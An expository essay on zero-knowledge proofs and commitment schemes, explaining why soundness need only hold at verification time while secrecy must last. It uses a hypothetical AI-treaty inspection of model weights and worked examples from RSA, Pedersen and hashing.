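# Why proof soundness must hold only at verification time while secrecy must last

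## What a proof and a commitment promise

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while disclosing nothing beyond its truth. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. An early use was to let people prove who they are without sending a password, and it has since spread to blockchains and to claims about machine-learning models. The party checking the statement gets an assurance that a false one will fail, and the party making it gets an assurance that its secrets will stay secret. Both assurances usually depend on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve, and such problems occasionally turn out to be easier than anyone thought. The first assurance has to hold only while somebody is checking the proof, but the second has to hold for as long as the secret matters, which can be decades.

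### A checkpoint and an inspector

Suppose that in 2027 two rival states have agreed that no developer may deploy a large AI model unless the model refuses, at some agreed rate, requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. A developer in one state has just trained a model and saved it as a checkpoint, a file that holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. An inspector from the other state wants to know whether the checkpoint meets the rule. The developer is willing to show that it does, but won't hand over the file because anyone who has the weights can run the model.

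The developer and the inspector first agree on the kind of test and the passing score. The developer then sends the inspector a short string of digits, computed from the weights, that fixes the checkpoint without revealing it. The inspector chooses the test prompts only after receiving this string. The developer runs the model on them, reports the score, and sends a proof that the fixed weights produce that score on those prompts. The inspector checks the proof and accepts or rejects it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a protocol with this order of steps because a developer who knew the prompts in advance could tune the checkpoint to pass them. The proof covers only the fixed weights, so checking whether the developer later deploys those weights requires other kinds of inspection.

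A real agreement would involve many more checks than this one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list rules that states might want to verify, including requirements that developers test their largest models for risks to international security, stop work on a model while its risks are unmanageable, and disclose how much computation went into training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, begin with more basic checks, such as where the AI chips are, whether a known data centre is running a bigger training run than the agreement allows, and whether the model under evaluation is the genuine one. They assume that a cheat has the resources of a state. Such checks could give inspectors access to secrets, and Baker and colleagues name the weights, the algorithms, and the training and user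 data. Most of the proposed methods rely on secure chips, sensors and interviews with staff. Cryptographic proofs play a smaller part, partly because of the computation they require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Yonadav Shavit's earlier judgement that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for large training runs.

### The parties and the promises

The developer in this story is the prover, who makes a claim and holds the secrets. The inspector is the verifier, who checks the claim. The transcript is the complete record of the messages between them, and either side can keep a copy.

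Soundness is the promise to the verifier: if the claim is false, then whatever the prover does, the verifier will reject it except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge is the promise to the prover: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Ong and Vadhan (2007), in *Zero Knowledge and Soundness are Symmetric*, describe zero knowledge as a secrecy condition and soundness as something closer to unforgeability. (There is a third requirement, completeness, which is simply that an honest prover with a true claim succeeds.)

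The short string that fixed the checkpoint is a commitment. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares a commitment to a locked box. The prover writes a value on paper, locks it in the box and gives the box to the verifier, but keeps the key. The commitment is hiding because the verifier cannot see inside the box, and binding because the prover can no longer change what is in it. To open the commitment, the prover hands over the key, which in the digital version is the value together with the random numbers used to make the commitment. The verifier then recomputes the string and checks that it matches. A prover can also commit to many values separately and open only some of them, and most zero-knowledge proofs depend on this.

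### Commit, challenge, respond

A classic example, which Manuel Blum devised in 1986, concerns a map of *n* towns with roads between some of them. The prover claims to know a round trip that visits every town exactly once, known to mathematicians as a Hamiltonian cycle. No fast general method for finding such a trip is known. The example is less special than it looks, because any claim with an efficiently checkable justification can be translated into a claim about a round trip on some map, including a claim about a model's score. Kolli and Anand (2026), in *Verification in ML*, their notes on a lecture by Goldwasser, set out the protocol. One round runs like this:

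1. **Commit.** The prover gives the towns new numbers at random. For every pair of towns it commits to a 1 if a road joins them and to a 0 if none does.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier tosses a coin and announces the result.
3. **Respond.** On heads, the prover opens all the commitments and reveals the renumbering, and the verifier checks that this is the public map. On tails, the prover opens only the *n* commitments that make up the round trip, and the verifier checks that they are all 1s and form a single loop through every town.

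If the map has no round trip, a cheating prover can prepare for heads by committing to the true map, or for tails by committing to a false map with a round trip added. It cannot prepare for both, so it passes a round with probability one half. After *k* rounds, each with a fresh renumbering, its chance of passing them all is 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds and one in a trillion for forty.

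That arithmetic assumes that the prover can't change what is in the boxes and the verifier can't see inside them without the key. A prover who could change committed values could pass every round for a false claim. It would commit to the true map every time, open it honestly on heads, and on tails open whichever entries it needs as 1s, even though it had committed some of them as 0s. A verifier who could read commitments without the key could learn the secret trip. On tails, the honest prover shows where the round trip runs on the renumbered map and leaves the rest of that map in locked boxes. If the verifier could read those too, it would have the whole renumbered map with the trip marked on it, and would only need to match it against the public map. For most maps that is far easier than finding a trip from scratch, and one such round is enough.

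*The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) describes a related protocol in which the secret is a colouring of a network in three colours such that no two neighbours match. The boxes contain the colouring itself with the colours swapped around, so reading them all immediately reveals a valid colouring. Similarly, an inspector who could read the commitment to the checkpoint would have the model's weights. A developer who could change that commitment could substitute a better-behaved model for the test.

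### Learning nothing, made exact

The standard definition of zero knowledge uses a simulator, an efficient program that produces transcripts that look like real ones without access to the secret or the prover. If such a program exists, the verifier could have produced the transcript without the prover, and so cannot have learned anything from it except that the claim is true.

For the map, the simulator guesses the coin flip before it commits. If it guesses heads, it commits to a renumbered copy of the public map. If it guesses tails, it commits to a loop through all the towns, with 0s everywhere else. If the guess is wrong, it discards the attempt and restarts the round, so each round takes two tries on average.

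A proof can convince a verifier even though anyone can fake its transcript. Damgård and Nielsen explain that the simulator can produce the messages in any order, starting with the answer, while a real prover has to commit before hearing the challenge. The verifier is convinced because it took part in the exchange and chose the challenge at random.

The simulator also shows where secrecy depends on the commitments. In a faked tails round, the unopened boxes hold only 0s, while in a real one they hold the rest of a map. Anyone who can read those boxes can tell the two rounds apart, so the protocol's zero knowledge is only as strong as the hiding of its commitments.

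### Three strengths of promise

Soundness, zero knowledge, hiding and binding each come in three strengths. A computational guarantee holds against opponents with limited computing power. A statistical guarantee holds against opponents with unlimited computing power, up to a negligible error, and a perfect guarantee does so with no error. An error is negligible if its probability shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys grow longer. Damgård and Nielsen suggest that in practice one might treat probabilities below about 2⁻⁵⁰ as negligible.

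They also give two ways to commit to a single bit *b* (0 or 1) that show the difference well. Both use RSA, an encryption system that is secure only as long as nobody can factor a certain large number *n*.

In what might be called the encrypted commitment, the prover picks a random number *x* whose last binary digit is *b* and sends

C = xᵉ mod n,

where *e* is a public exponent and "mod n" means the remainder after division by *n*. Only one *x* fits a given C, so the binding is perfect and no computer, however large, can open C to the other bit. The hiding is computational, because anyone who factors *n* can recover *x* and read off *b*.

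In the masked commitment, the verifier supplies a number *y*, and the prover picks a random *r* and sends

C = yᵇ · rᵉ mod n.

Multiplying by rᵉ gives C exactly the same distribution whether *b* is 0 or 1, so the hiding is perfect. This time the binding is computational. To open one C both ways, a cheating prover needs numbers r₀ and r₁ with r₀ᵉ = y · r₁ᵉ (mod n), and then r₀/r₁ is an *e*-th root of *y*, which RSA makes hard to find. So factoring *n* exposes the prover's secret under the encrypted commitment but lets the prover cheat under the masked one. No scheme between two parties exchanging ordinary digital messages can make both hiding and binding unconditional.

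The choice of commitment affects what a protocol using it can guarantee. With encrypted commitments, the round-trip protocol is a proof in the strict sense, sound against every prover, but its zero knowledge is only computational. With masked commitments, its zero knowledge is perfect, but it is sound only against provers with limited computing power, which makes it an argument. The term comes from Gilles Brassard and Claude Crépeau, who name David Chaum as co-inventor of the idea behind it. In *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, Brassard and Crépeau (1990) use it wherever the verifier's confidence rests on an assumption, for example that the prover cannot solve a certain problem while the protocol is running. They objected very strongly to colleagues who said "pseudo-proof" instead, with some justification, because an argument can provide perfect zero knowledge for any claim of the round-trip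 kind, and strict proofs are unlikely ever to do the same.

People ignore most of these distinctions in everyday usage. Block (2026) counts roughly 24 notions of zero-knowledge proof in the lecture slides *Advanced Crypto*, and assumes that people who use the phrase mean at least that both promises hold computationally. The protocol of Liang and colleagues is called a zero-knowledge proof but is an argument.

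### With and without a conversation

The map protocol is interactive because the verifier has to be present to toss the coin. A non-interactive proof is a single message that the prover can publish and anybody can check later. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced the usual method for making one in 1986. The prover runs its commitments through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short, random-looking string, and takes the coin tosses from the output. Changing a commitment changes the tosses unpredictably, so a cheating prover can only keep trying new commitments until it gets tosses that suit it, and with enough rounds it has almost no chance of succeeding.

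### What counts as a break

A break is a method or machine that can feasibly solve a problem whose hardness a scheme relies on. It can arise in three ways.

One is a new algorithm. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours. Recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK was expected to take 2⁶⁴ steps, and the attack reduced this to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, so whether this is a break depends on the key size. By contrast, SIKE, an earlier candidate in a related competition, was broken completely in an hour on a laptop.

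A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the many commitments and proofs that rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent that takes one known number, or one point on an elliptic curve, to another. On ordinary computers, the best attacks on elliptic curves take roughly as many steps as the square root of the size of the group of points, as *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) notes, or about 2¹²⁸ for the common 256-bit curves. Shor's algorithm, which needs a quantum computer, takes only polynomial time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, compared with about 9 million in an earlier design for different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few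 as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a far lower figure in its title. Babbush and colleagues reduced the resources needed for the attack by a factor of two to three, but published a zero-knowledge proof instead of their circuits, according to Schrottenloher (2026) in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*.

The remaining way is computing power alone. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports the factoring of a 250-digit number with a known algorithm and about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines for a few months. Damgård and Nielsen warn that a problem can be hard in the theorist's sense, meaning that the work required rises steeply as the numbers grow, and still be easy at the size people use.

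All three routes give only computational guarantees. A masked commitment contains no information about *b*, so even a better algorithm or a bigger machine could not recover *b* from it.

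## Why a later break exposes secrets but does not undo a checked proof

Suppose the inspector accepts the developer's proof in 2027, and in 2034 somebody finds a fast way to factor the numbers behind the commitments. To cheat, the developer would have needed that method before the inspector accepted the proof, so getting it in 2034 is too late. But the inspector still has a copy of every message, and if those messages contain the encrypted weights, the inspector can now read them.

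The argument outlined above relies on several assumptions. This section states them as separate premises because later sections examine cases where they fail.

### Four premises for the verdict

An old verdict survives a later break if all of these hold:

- **S1.** The verdict depends only on messages that the verifier received by the time of checking.
- **S2.** The claim is complete at that time, with nothing left to open.
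- **S3.** Nobody could carry out the break by then.
- **S4.** The verifier relies on the verdict it reached, and not on a fresh check of the transcript.

S1 follows from the way cryptographers define a verifier. Barak, Kalai and colleagues (2024), in *On the works of Avi Wigderson*, model each party as an algorithm that takes its current state and the latest message, and returns a new state and a reply. The verdict is the verifier's final output, so it has the form

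verdict = V(x, r, m₁, …, mₖ),

where x is the claim, r is the verifier's coin tosses and m₁ to mₖ are the prover's messages. In the checkpoint case, everything in the brackets dates from 14 June 2027 or earlier.

If the claim was false, the inspector could have accepted it only if the developer found messages that made V return "accept". Soundness means that the developer had a negligible chance of finding such messages without the break, and S3 means that it didn't have the break. So the claim was true, up to that negligible chance. It also stays true, because it is about the score of one fixed file on one fixed set of prompts.

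S2 excludes claims that depend partly on commitments not yet opened. Suppose the developer also promised to open its commitment in 2035, when the weights will have lost their value, so that historians can see what the inspector tested. With masked commitments, a developer that could factor by 2035 could open its commitment to different weights. The 2027 verdict on the score would still hold, but historians could not rely on the opening to learn which weights were tested.

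S3 is about the prover and anyone who might help it. An inspector who could factor would endanger the developer's secrets but not the verdict. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, the zero-knowledge proof that the attack circuits exist relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer big enough to run such an attack could also forge the proof. The paper calls this "a practical irony" and treats the proof as sound because no such computer exists yet, which is exactly S3.

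Even when S3 holds, faulty software can let a false claim through. Craig Gidney, one of the people behind that proof, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Keegan Ryan found bugs in its public code, since fixed, that made it possible to get invalid circuits accepted. Exploiting them would not have required a quantum computer. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, expects bugs to be a far bigger risk than quantum computers for years to come, as he writes in *Quantum computing and blockchains* for the investment firm a16z crypto.

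S4 concerns what people do after the proof is checked. If the inspector writes "accepted" in a file in 2027 and a colleague acts on that note in 2035, the colleague is trusting the inspector and the filing system. If the colleague instead runs the verification program again on the stored transcript, that is a new check, so S3 must hold in 2035.

### Three premises for the leak

A later break exposes the prover's secret if all of these hold:

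- **H1.** The transcript survives and nobody can recall it.
- **H2.** The transcript determines the secret for a reader with enough computing power.
- **H3.** The break comes within the secrecy period, the time for which disclosure would still do harm.

The verdict is safe only if every S premise holds, but one failed H premise is enough to keep the secret safe.

The prover can do little about H1. The inspector has a legitimate copy of the transcript, and a promise to delete it is very hard to check. Anyone who intercepted the messages may also have a copy. In the a16z crypto article, Thaler writes that states are surely already storing encrypted American government traffic to decrypt it years from now, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". Upgrading the cryptography later doesn't protect copies already stored. In a Federal Reserve paper, Mascelli and Rodden (2025) argue that a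 blockchain's maintainers could upgrade it in time to protect its integrity against quantum computers, but that the privacy of transactions already recorded would remain at risk.

The prover has most control over H2, because it depends on the commitments and the rest of the protocol. Barak and colleagues explain that when a protocol's commitments hide only computationally, the parties may learn nothing extra while it runs, but information can leak many years later if computers become strong enough. Security is called everlasting if its computational assumptions need to hold only during the protocol. With masked commitments, H2 fails because every possible secret fits the commitments equally well.

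The length of what the developer sends also matters. A string of a few hundred digits can't by itself determine billions of weights, because a vast number of different checkpoints would produce the same string. An encrypted commitment fits only one value, so it must be at least as long as the value it hides. The danger to the checkpoint therefore comes from longer messages, such as a separate encrypted commitment to each weight.

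H2 applies to everything the prover sends or publishes, including whatever accompanies the proof. Thaler points out that zk-SNARKs, the short non-interactive proofs common on blockchains, keep their zero knowledge even against a quantum computer, including those whose soundness rests on elliptic curves. But many privacy-focused blockchains also encrypt or otherwise hide recipients and amounts, and a quantum computer could uncover some of that information. He thinks the public record of Monero, one such blockchain, would largely be enough on its own to reconstruct who paid whom. He also thinks the Federal Reserve is wrong to use Bitcoin as an example of this risk, because Bitcoin's transactions are already public.

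H3 can fail because the secret loses its value before the break, as happened very quickly with the secret attack circuits. Gidney writes that the team didn't expect the secret to last the year, since a careful reader could work out the main idea from the team's earlier papers. André Schrottenloher did so within about two months and published circuits that needed similar resources. After that, people would have learned very little from a break that revealed the original circuits.

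### The two conditions as dates

The premises reduce to two comparisons. The break date is the day on which the relevant opponent can first carry out a break, whether or not the public knows. The last reliance date is the last day on which anyone draws a conclusion from a proof or from an opening of a commitment. The verdict is safe if

break date for the prover > last reliance date,

and the secret is safe if

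break date for anyone who holds the transcript > end of the secrecy period.

When S1, S2 and S4 hold, the last reliance date is the day of checking, and the first condition is equivalent to S3. The second condition matters only when H1 and H2 hold, in which case it is equivalent to H3 being false. The two conditions have separate break dates because the opponents differ. A state that secretly builds a quantum computer might use it to read a rival's transcripts long before any developer could use one to cheat.

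Some illustrative dates show how the two conditions apply to the 2027 case. The inspector checks the proof on 14 June 2027 and nobody checks it again, so that is the last reliance date. The developer expects the weights to be worth stealing until 14 June 2037, and the break date for everybody is 1 March 2034. The first condition holds with more than six years to spare. The second fails by more than three years, and during that time, if H2 holds, anyone with the transcript can read weights that are still worth stealing.

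If the developer's rivals would still benefit from the weights in 2047, the weights must stay secret for ten more years, but the soundness condition doesn't change. If someone instead checked the transcript again in 2035, the last date on which anyone relies on the proof's soundness would fall after the break, and the secrecy condition would stay the same.

The developer and the inspector have to worry about secrecy if the commitments are encrypted and about soundness if they are masked. The table shows what happens to the 2027 check for three possible break dates, assuming the rest of the protocol is as strong as the commitments.

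| Break date | Encrypted commitments | Masked commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Verdict safe; weights readable from the start | Developer could have cheated; weights safe |
| 2034 | Verdict safe; weights readable while they still matter | Verdict safe; weights safe |
| 2040 | Verdict safe; weights readable after they stop mattering | Verdict safe; weights safe |

Masked commitments do worse only if the break exists before the inspector checks the proof. This is the practical reason to prefer them, but it is only as strong as the inspector's reasons for believing S3. The date of a break also matters for ordinary encryption. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argues that all systems using vulnerable cryptography need replacing before large quantum computers arrive, and that those protecting long-term secrets need replacing even sooner.

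### Cheating in real time and cheating afterwards

The dates don't show how long a break takes to run, which is what first drew attention to the asymmetry. In *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988) distinguish real-time cheating, which must succeed while the protocol is running, from retroactive cheating, which someone can do later by analyzing the transcript.

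Among their examples are two commitments that use the same formula. The prover commits to a bit *b* by picking a random number *r* and sending

C = sᵇ · r² mod n.

The versions differ in who chooses *n* and *s*, and in whether *s* is a square, meaning the remainder when some squared number is divided by *n*.

In the masked version, the verifier chooses *n* and *s*, making *s* a square mod *n*. Suppose *n* is 77, which is much too small to be safe, and *s* is 23, which is 10² mod 77. To commit to 0, the prover might pick *r* = 5 and send 25. But 25 is also 23 · 39² mod 77, so the prover could also open the commitment as a 1 by revealing 39. A prover who knew that 10 is a square root of 23 could find 39 by dividing 5 by 10 (mod 77). At realistic sizes, finding such a root is as hard as factoring *n*.

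In the encrypted version, the prover chooses both numbers and makes *s* a non-square that is hard to recognise as one without the factors of *n*. With n = 77 and s = 6, committing to 0 with r = 5 again gives 25, while committing to 1 gives 6 · 25 = 73 mod 77. Each of these values fits only one bit. Anyone who finds that 77 = 7 × 11 can tell which bit was committed by checking whether the value is a square mod 7. 25 leaves a remainder of 4, which is a square mod 7, and 73 leaves 3, which is not.

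So a factoring method defeats both versions, but it has to meet a deadline only in the masked one. There, a cheating prover needs the square root of *s* before the end of the first round whose challenge it isn't ready for. In the road-map protocol, that is quite likely to be the first or second round. Under the encrypted version, the verifier can take as long as it likes to factor *n*, and the prover, Brassard and colleagues write, "could never participate with peace of mind". In their example, an algorithm that factors *n* in two weeks would ruin the encrypted version but have no immediate effect on the masked one.

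In the masked version, secrecy requires *s* to be a square. The verifier demonstrates this at the start with a zero-knowledge proof, which leaves a tiny chance that the verifier has cheated. To remove that chance, Brassard and colleagues suggest that the verifier tell the prover the square root of *s* at the end. Knowing this number earlier would have let the prover open every commitment both ways. An honest verifier can reveal it at the end because the checking is over and no commitments remain to be opened.

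A year later, two of the three, Brassard and Crépeau, proposed the word "argument" in a paper on the same subject. They observe that computational zero-knowledge proofs and perfect zero-knowledge arguments have largely the same strengths and weaknesses, but with the prover and verifier exchanged. Only timing breaks this symmetry. Their example is an algorithm that needs a few months on a CRAY, a supercomputer of the period. It would be a problem for the proofs, because a verifier could run it on an old transcript, but it would have no real consequence for the arguments.

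### Security that has to last ten minutes

In *Perfect Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP Using Any One-Way Permutation*, Naor, Ostrovsky and colleagues (1998) call this kind of soundness "on-line". They argue that the state of the art is decent evidence that nobody will solve a given problem in the next ten minutes, even though it may be unreasonable to assume that nobody ever will. With a computational zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, somebody who breaks the assumption after 100 years can still extract the secret.

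Earlier arguments with perfect zero knowledge relied on particular algebraic problems such as factoring, or on hash functions that people knew how to build only from such problems. If on-line security had required one of these, an advance in number theory could have removed it altogether. Naor and colleagues showed that any one-way permutation is enough. This is a function *f* that rearranges all the strings of *n* bits among themselves and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Committing to a bit *b* then works like this:

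1. The prover picks a random string *x*, computes y = f(x), and keeps both secret.
2. The verifier asks n − 1 random questions about *y*. Each asks whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. The prover answers each question before hearing the next.
3. Exactly two strings now fit all the answers, and one of them is *y*. The prover sends one more bit, which states whether *y* is the first or the second of them, flipped if *b* is 1.
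4. To open the commitment, the prover reveals *x*. The verifier computes f(x), checks it against the answers and works out *b*.

To the verifier, the two strings are equally likely to be *y*, so the hiding is perfect. To open the commitment the other way, the prover would have to invert *f* on the other string. The verifier asks its questions one at a time, which prevents the prover from seeing them all before choosing two strings it already knows how to invert.

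In 2006 Nguyen, Ong and Vadhan, in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP from Any One-Way Function*, reduced the requirement further, to any function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. This is close to the weakest requirement that could suffice. They too prefer to give secrecy the stronger guarantee, because soundness has to withstand only the computing power an adversary has today.

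Quantum computers make the difference between fast and slow breaks matter in practice. To intercept a Bitcoin payment, a thief must find the owner's key in the roughly ten minutes before the network records the payment, but a thief attacking a key already exposed on an idle account has days or longer. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates that a quantum computer with superconducting circuits could find a key in about nine minutes. Machines built from neutral atoms or trapped ions are a hundred to a thousand times slower. Like the two-week factoring algorithm of 1988, the first of these machines would probably be too slow to meet a short deadline, so they could attack only the idle accounts.

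The nine minutes assume that the machine has done half the calculation in advance, using numbers that are the same for every Bitcoin user. A cheating prover could prepare in the same way, so the ten-minute argument works best when the verifier chooses fresh numbers at the start of each conversation. If the inspector used the same *n* for every visit, a developer with a two-week factoring method could start work after the first visit and be ready for the next. Non-interactive proofs usually remove the time limit, since the prover can work for as long as it likes before publishing. For these proofs, S3 has to mean that the prover had no feasible break, however slow, on the day of checking.

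### What forging an old proof could mean

Under the four S premises, a future computer cannot "forge" today's proofs in the sense of changing a verdict that the verifier has already reached.

It might instead mean making a new transcript that supports a false claim and looks old. After a break, this can be easy. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could produce a convincing elliptic-curve proof of a false statement and date it 2027. For an interactive protocol, a simulator may be able to produce the transcript even without a break. So a stored proof is good evidence only for someone who knows when it was made. In the a16z crypto article, Thaler likewise writes that a digital signature that predates the quantum computer can't be a forgery, "as long as you know" that it does.

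A later break can also cast doubt on a past verdict without changing it. Brassard and colleagues end their paper with a prover who uses the masked commitments to convince a sceptic that she has proved a theorem. Without any assumptions, the sceptic can conclude that the prover has either a proof or "hot results on integer factoring". Every accepted argument, unlike a strict proof, leaves the verifier in this position. Normally the second possibility is too far-fetched to matter. But if factoring turns out in 2034 to be easy, people may reasonably wonder whether the developer's mathematicians already knew in 2027. Their doubts would be about S3, and rereading the transcript could not settle them.

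The second half of the joke is that no assumptions are needed if the theorem is "I have an efficient factoring algorithm", since the sceptic should believe it whether the proof is genuine or forged. The proof about the quantum circuits is close to this case in practice. Leaving bugs aside, anyone who forged it by breaking the curves would have needed a quantum computer able to run such circuits, which would be far more alarming than the circuits themselves. Schrottenloher's published circuits have since shown that attacks needing about the same resources exist, so that conclusion no longer depends on the proof.

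## Why no commitment can be both permanently secret and permanently binding

A commitment that hides its contents as well as the masked commitment and is as binding as the encrypted one would suit both the developer and the inspector. But a short proof shows that two parties who exchange only ordinary digital messages can't create one.

### The proof

Suppose the prover commits to a bit by sending a single string, computed from the bit and random numbers. The statistical distance between commitments to 0 and commitments to 1, written ε, is the largest gap, over all sets of strings, between the chance that a commitment to 0 lands in the set and the chance that a commitment to 1 does. At ε = 0 the two kinds of commitment have the same distribution, and at ε = 1 a reader with unlimited computing power can always tell them apart.

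Some strings may open to 0 but not to 1. A commitment to 1 is never one of these strings, because an honest prover can always open what it sent, so a commitment to 0 is one of them with probability at most ε. A commitment to 0 can therefore also be opened to 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. A prover with unlimited computing power can find that opening by trying every possible choice of random numbers. If ε is 0.01, it can switch from 0 to 1 at least 99% of the time. A prover that plans to cheat from the start can do better, because it needs only one string that opens to both bits and can send that string every time.

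*Theory and Practice of Secret Commitment*, Shai Halevi's MIT thesis, extends the argument to commitments made in a conversation of any length, with the transcript taking the place of the string. After committing honestly to 0, the prover searches for random choices that would have led it to send the same messages while committing to 1. It doesn't need to know the verifier's private random numbers, because the verifier would have replied in the same way to the same messages.

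Halevi also shows why a permanently hiding commitment needs some contribution from the verifier. If the prover sends one message with no setup, some string with two openings already exists, and anyone who has the string and both openings in advance can cheat without computing anything. In the masked commitments described earlier, the verifier supplies a fresh *y* or *s*, so a string prepared in advance is useless. Halevi's result doesn't cover a cheater who still has to find such a string, and many practical schemes rely on this exception.

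### Moving the guarantee with one extra number

Torben Pedersen's commitment scheme of 1991 is a standard example of permanent hiding, and small numbers are enough to see how it works. Take remainders modulo 23. The powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps, so exponents matter only modulo 11. The public numbers are g = 2 and h = 13, which happens to be 2⁷. To commit to a value *m* between 0 and 10, the prover picks a random *r* in the same range and sends

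C = gᵐ · hʳ mod 23.

For m = 3 and r = 5 this is 2³ · 13⁵ = 2³⁸ = 2⁵ = 9. But 9 has an opening to every other value too:

| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

For each *m*, exactly one *r* produces the commitment 9. The prover chose *r* at random, so seeing a 9 gives the verifier no reason to prefer one *m* over another, and the statistical distance between commitments to different values of *m* is zero.

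To move from one column to another, the prover has to solve m + 7r = 5 (mod 11), which requires knowing the 7. A prover who knows it can open 9 to m = 8 by revealing r = 9. Any two openings reveal the 7, since (3 − 8)/(9 − 5) = 7 (mod 11), so cheating is exactly as hard as finding the discrete logarithm of *h*. Brassard and colleagues describe a similar commitment to a single bit and note that the prover can check the public numbers without help, whereas in their factoring version the verifier had to prove that *s* was a square.

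Suppose the prover also sends gʳ. The pair (gʳ, gᵐhʳ) is an ElGamal encryption of gᵐ, here (9, 9). The second 9 is the same Pedersen commitment as before. The first fixes *r*, because 5 is the only exponent in the range for which 2ʳ = 9. Only one column of the table has r = 5, so the prover is permanently committed to m = 3, however much computing power it acquires.

The drawback is that a reader who knows the secret exponent 7 can recover *m*. Raising the first number to the seventh power gives hʳ = 4, and dividing the second number by 4 gives 8, which is 2³, so *m* = 3. The same secret exponent therefore lets the prover cheat in Pedersen's scheme and lets the verifier read the committed value in ElGamal's.

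### How long the salt has to be

In practice, people often commit by hashing. To commit to a message *m*, the prover picks a random string called a salt and sends the digest H(*m*, salt), then later opens the commitment by revealing *m* and the salt. Whether this hides *m* permanently depends on the length of the salt. This is easiest to see if H behaves like a random function with a 256-bit digest.

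With a 512-bit salt, there are 2⁵¹² salts and only 2²⁵⁶ digests. For any given *m*, about 2²⁵⁶ salts lead to each digest, give or take roughly 2¹²⁸. A reader with unlimited computing power can count these salts for two candidate values of *m* and guess the one with more, but the counts differ by only about one part in 2¹²⁸. The statistical distance is therefore about 2⁻¹²⁸, so the hiding is statistical.

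With a 128-bit salt, any given *m* can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible 256-bit digests, so a wrong candidate has a matching salt with probability of only about 2⁻¹²⁸. If the prover has committed to a test score between 0 and 100, a reader with unlimited computing power can try every salt with every score, and almost certainly only the true score will match. The hiding is therefore only computational, although the search takes about 2¹³⁵ hashes, which is far out of reach today. A 256-bit salt, as long as the digest, is still too short, since the reader could rule out about 37% of the wrong candidates. Beyond that length, every two extra bits of salt halve the statistical distance between the digest distributions of different messages. Going from 128 bits to 512 adds 48 bytes to the salt.

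Real hash functions are not random functions, though. People choose them because nobody can find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same digest, and that property doesn't guarantee secrecy. A function that copied the first bit of the message into its digest could still be collision-free. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* (Halevi and Micali, 1996) gives this kind of leak as one reason why adding a salt may fail. The other reason is that the number of salts that produce a given digest might vary a lot from one message to another, and a reader with unlimited computing power could count them.

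Their remedy needs no further assumption about the hash function:

1. The prover picks a random string *r*, several times longer than the digest, and computes y = H(r).
2. It picks a random grid A of 0s and 1s, multiplies *r* by it to get a string as long as the message, and adds that string to the message to get a masked message *b*.
3. It sends *y*, A and *b*.
4. To open the commitment, it reveals *r*. The verifier checks that H(r) = y and removes the mask.

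The digest is too short to determine *r*. Multiplying by A turns the remaining uncertainty into an almost uniformly random string, so *b* reveals almost nothing about the message. For a digest of *k* bits, Halevi and Micali prove that the distance is below 2⁻ᵏ, whatever function H is. Opening the commitment in two ways would require a collision. If the prover hashes a long message before committing to it, the commitment takes about 9k bits, or under 300 bytes for a 256-bit digest.

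In *Statistical Secrecy and Multi-Bit Commitments*, Damgård, Pedersen and Pfitzmann (1996) give a closely related scheme that they had sketched three years earlier. They also show that the total leakage from many commitments grows no faster than the number of commitments. If each leaks at most 2⁻¹²⁸ bits of information, a billion of them leak at most about 2⁻⁹⁸ bits.

### The same limit for proofs

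The limit on commitments doesn't automatically apply to proofs, because a proof doesn't have to use commitments. Some claims have proofs that are both sound against every prover and perfectly zero-knowledge, such as the claim that two maps are the same map with the towns renumbered. The prover publishes a freshly renumbered copy, the verifier then tosses a coin to choose one of the originals, and the prover shows how to renumber that original to get the copy. If the claim is false, the copy can match only one of the originals, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time.

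In *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge*, Fortnow found that such claims must be special. He considers what happens when the simulator is run on a false claim. In the example of the two maps, the simulator picks the coin toss first and then renumbers the corresponding map. When the maps differ, its transcripts still look convincing, but the renumbered copy reveals the coin toss because it matches only one of the originals.

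This leads to a proof of the opposite claim, that the maps differ. The verifier secretly picks one of the maps, renumbers it and asks an unlimited prover which one it was. The prover always knows if the maps differ, but can only guess if they are the same. Fortnow shows more generally that every kind of claim with a perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proof also has a short interactive proof for the cases where the claim is false.

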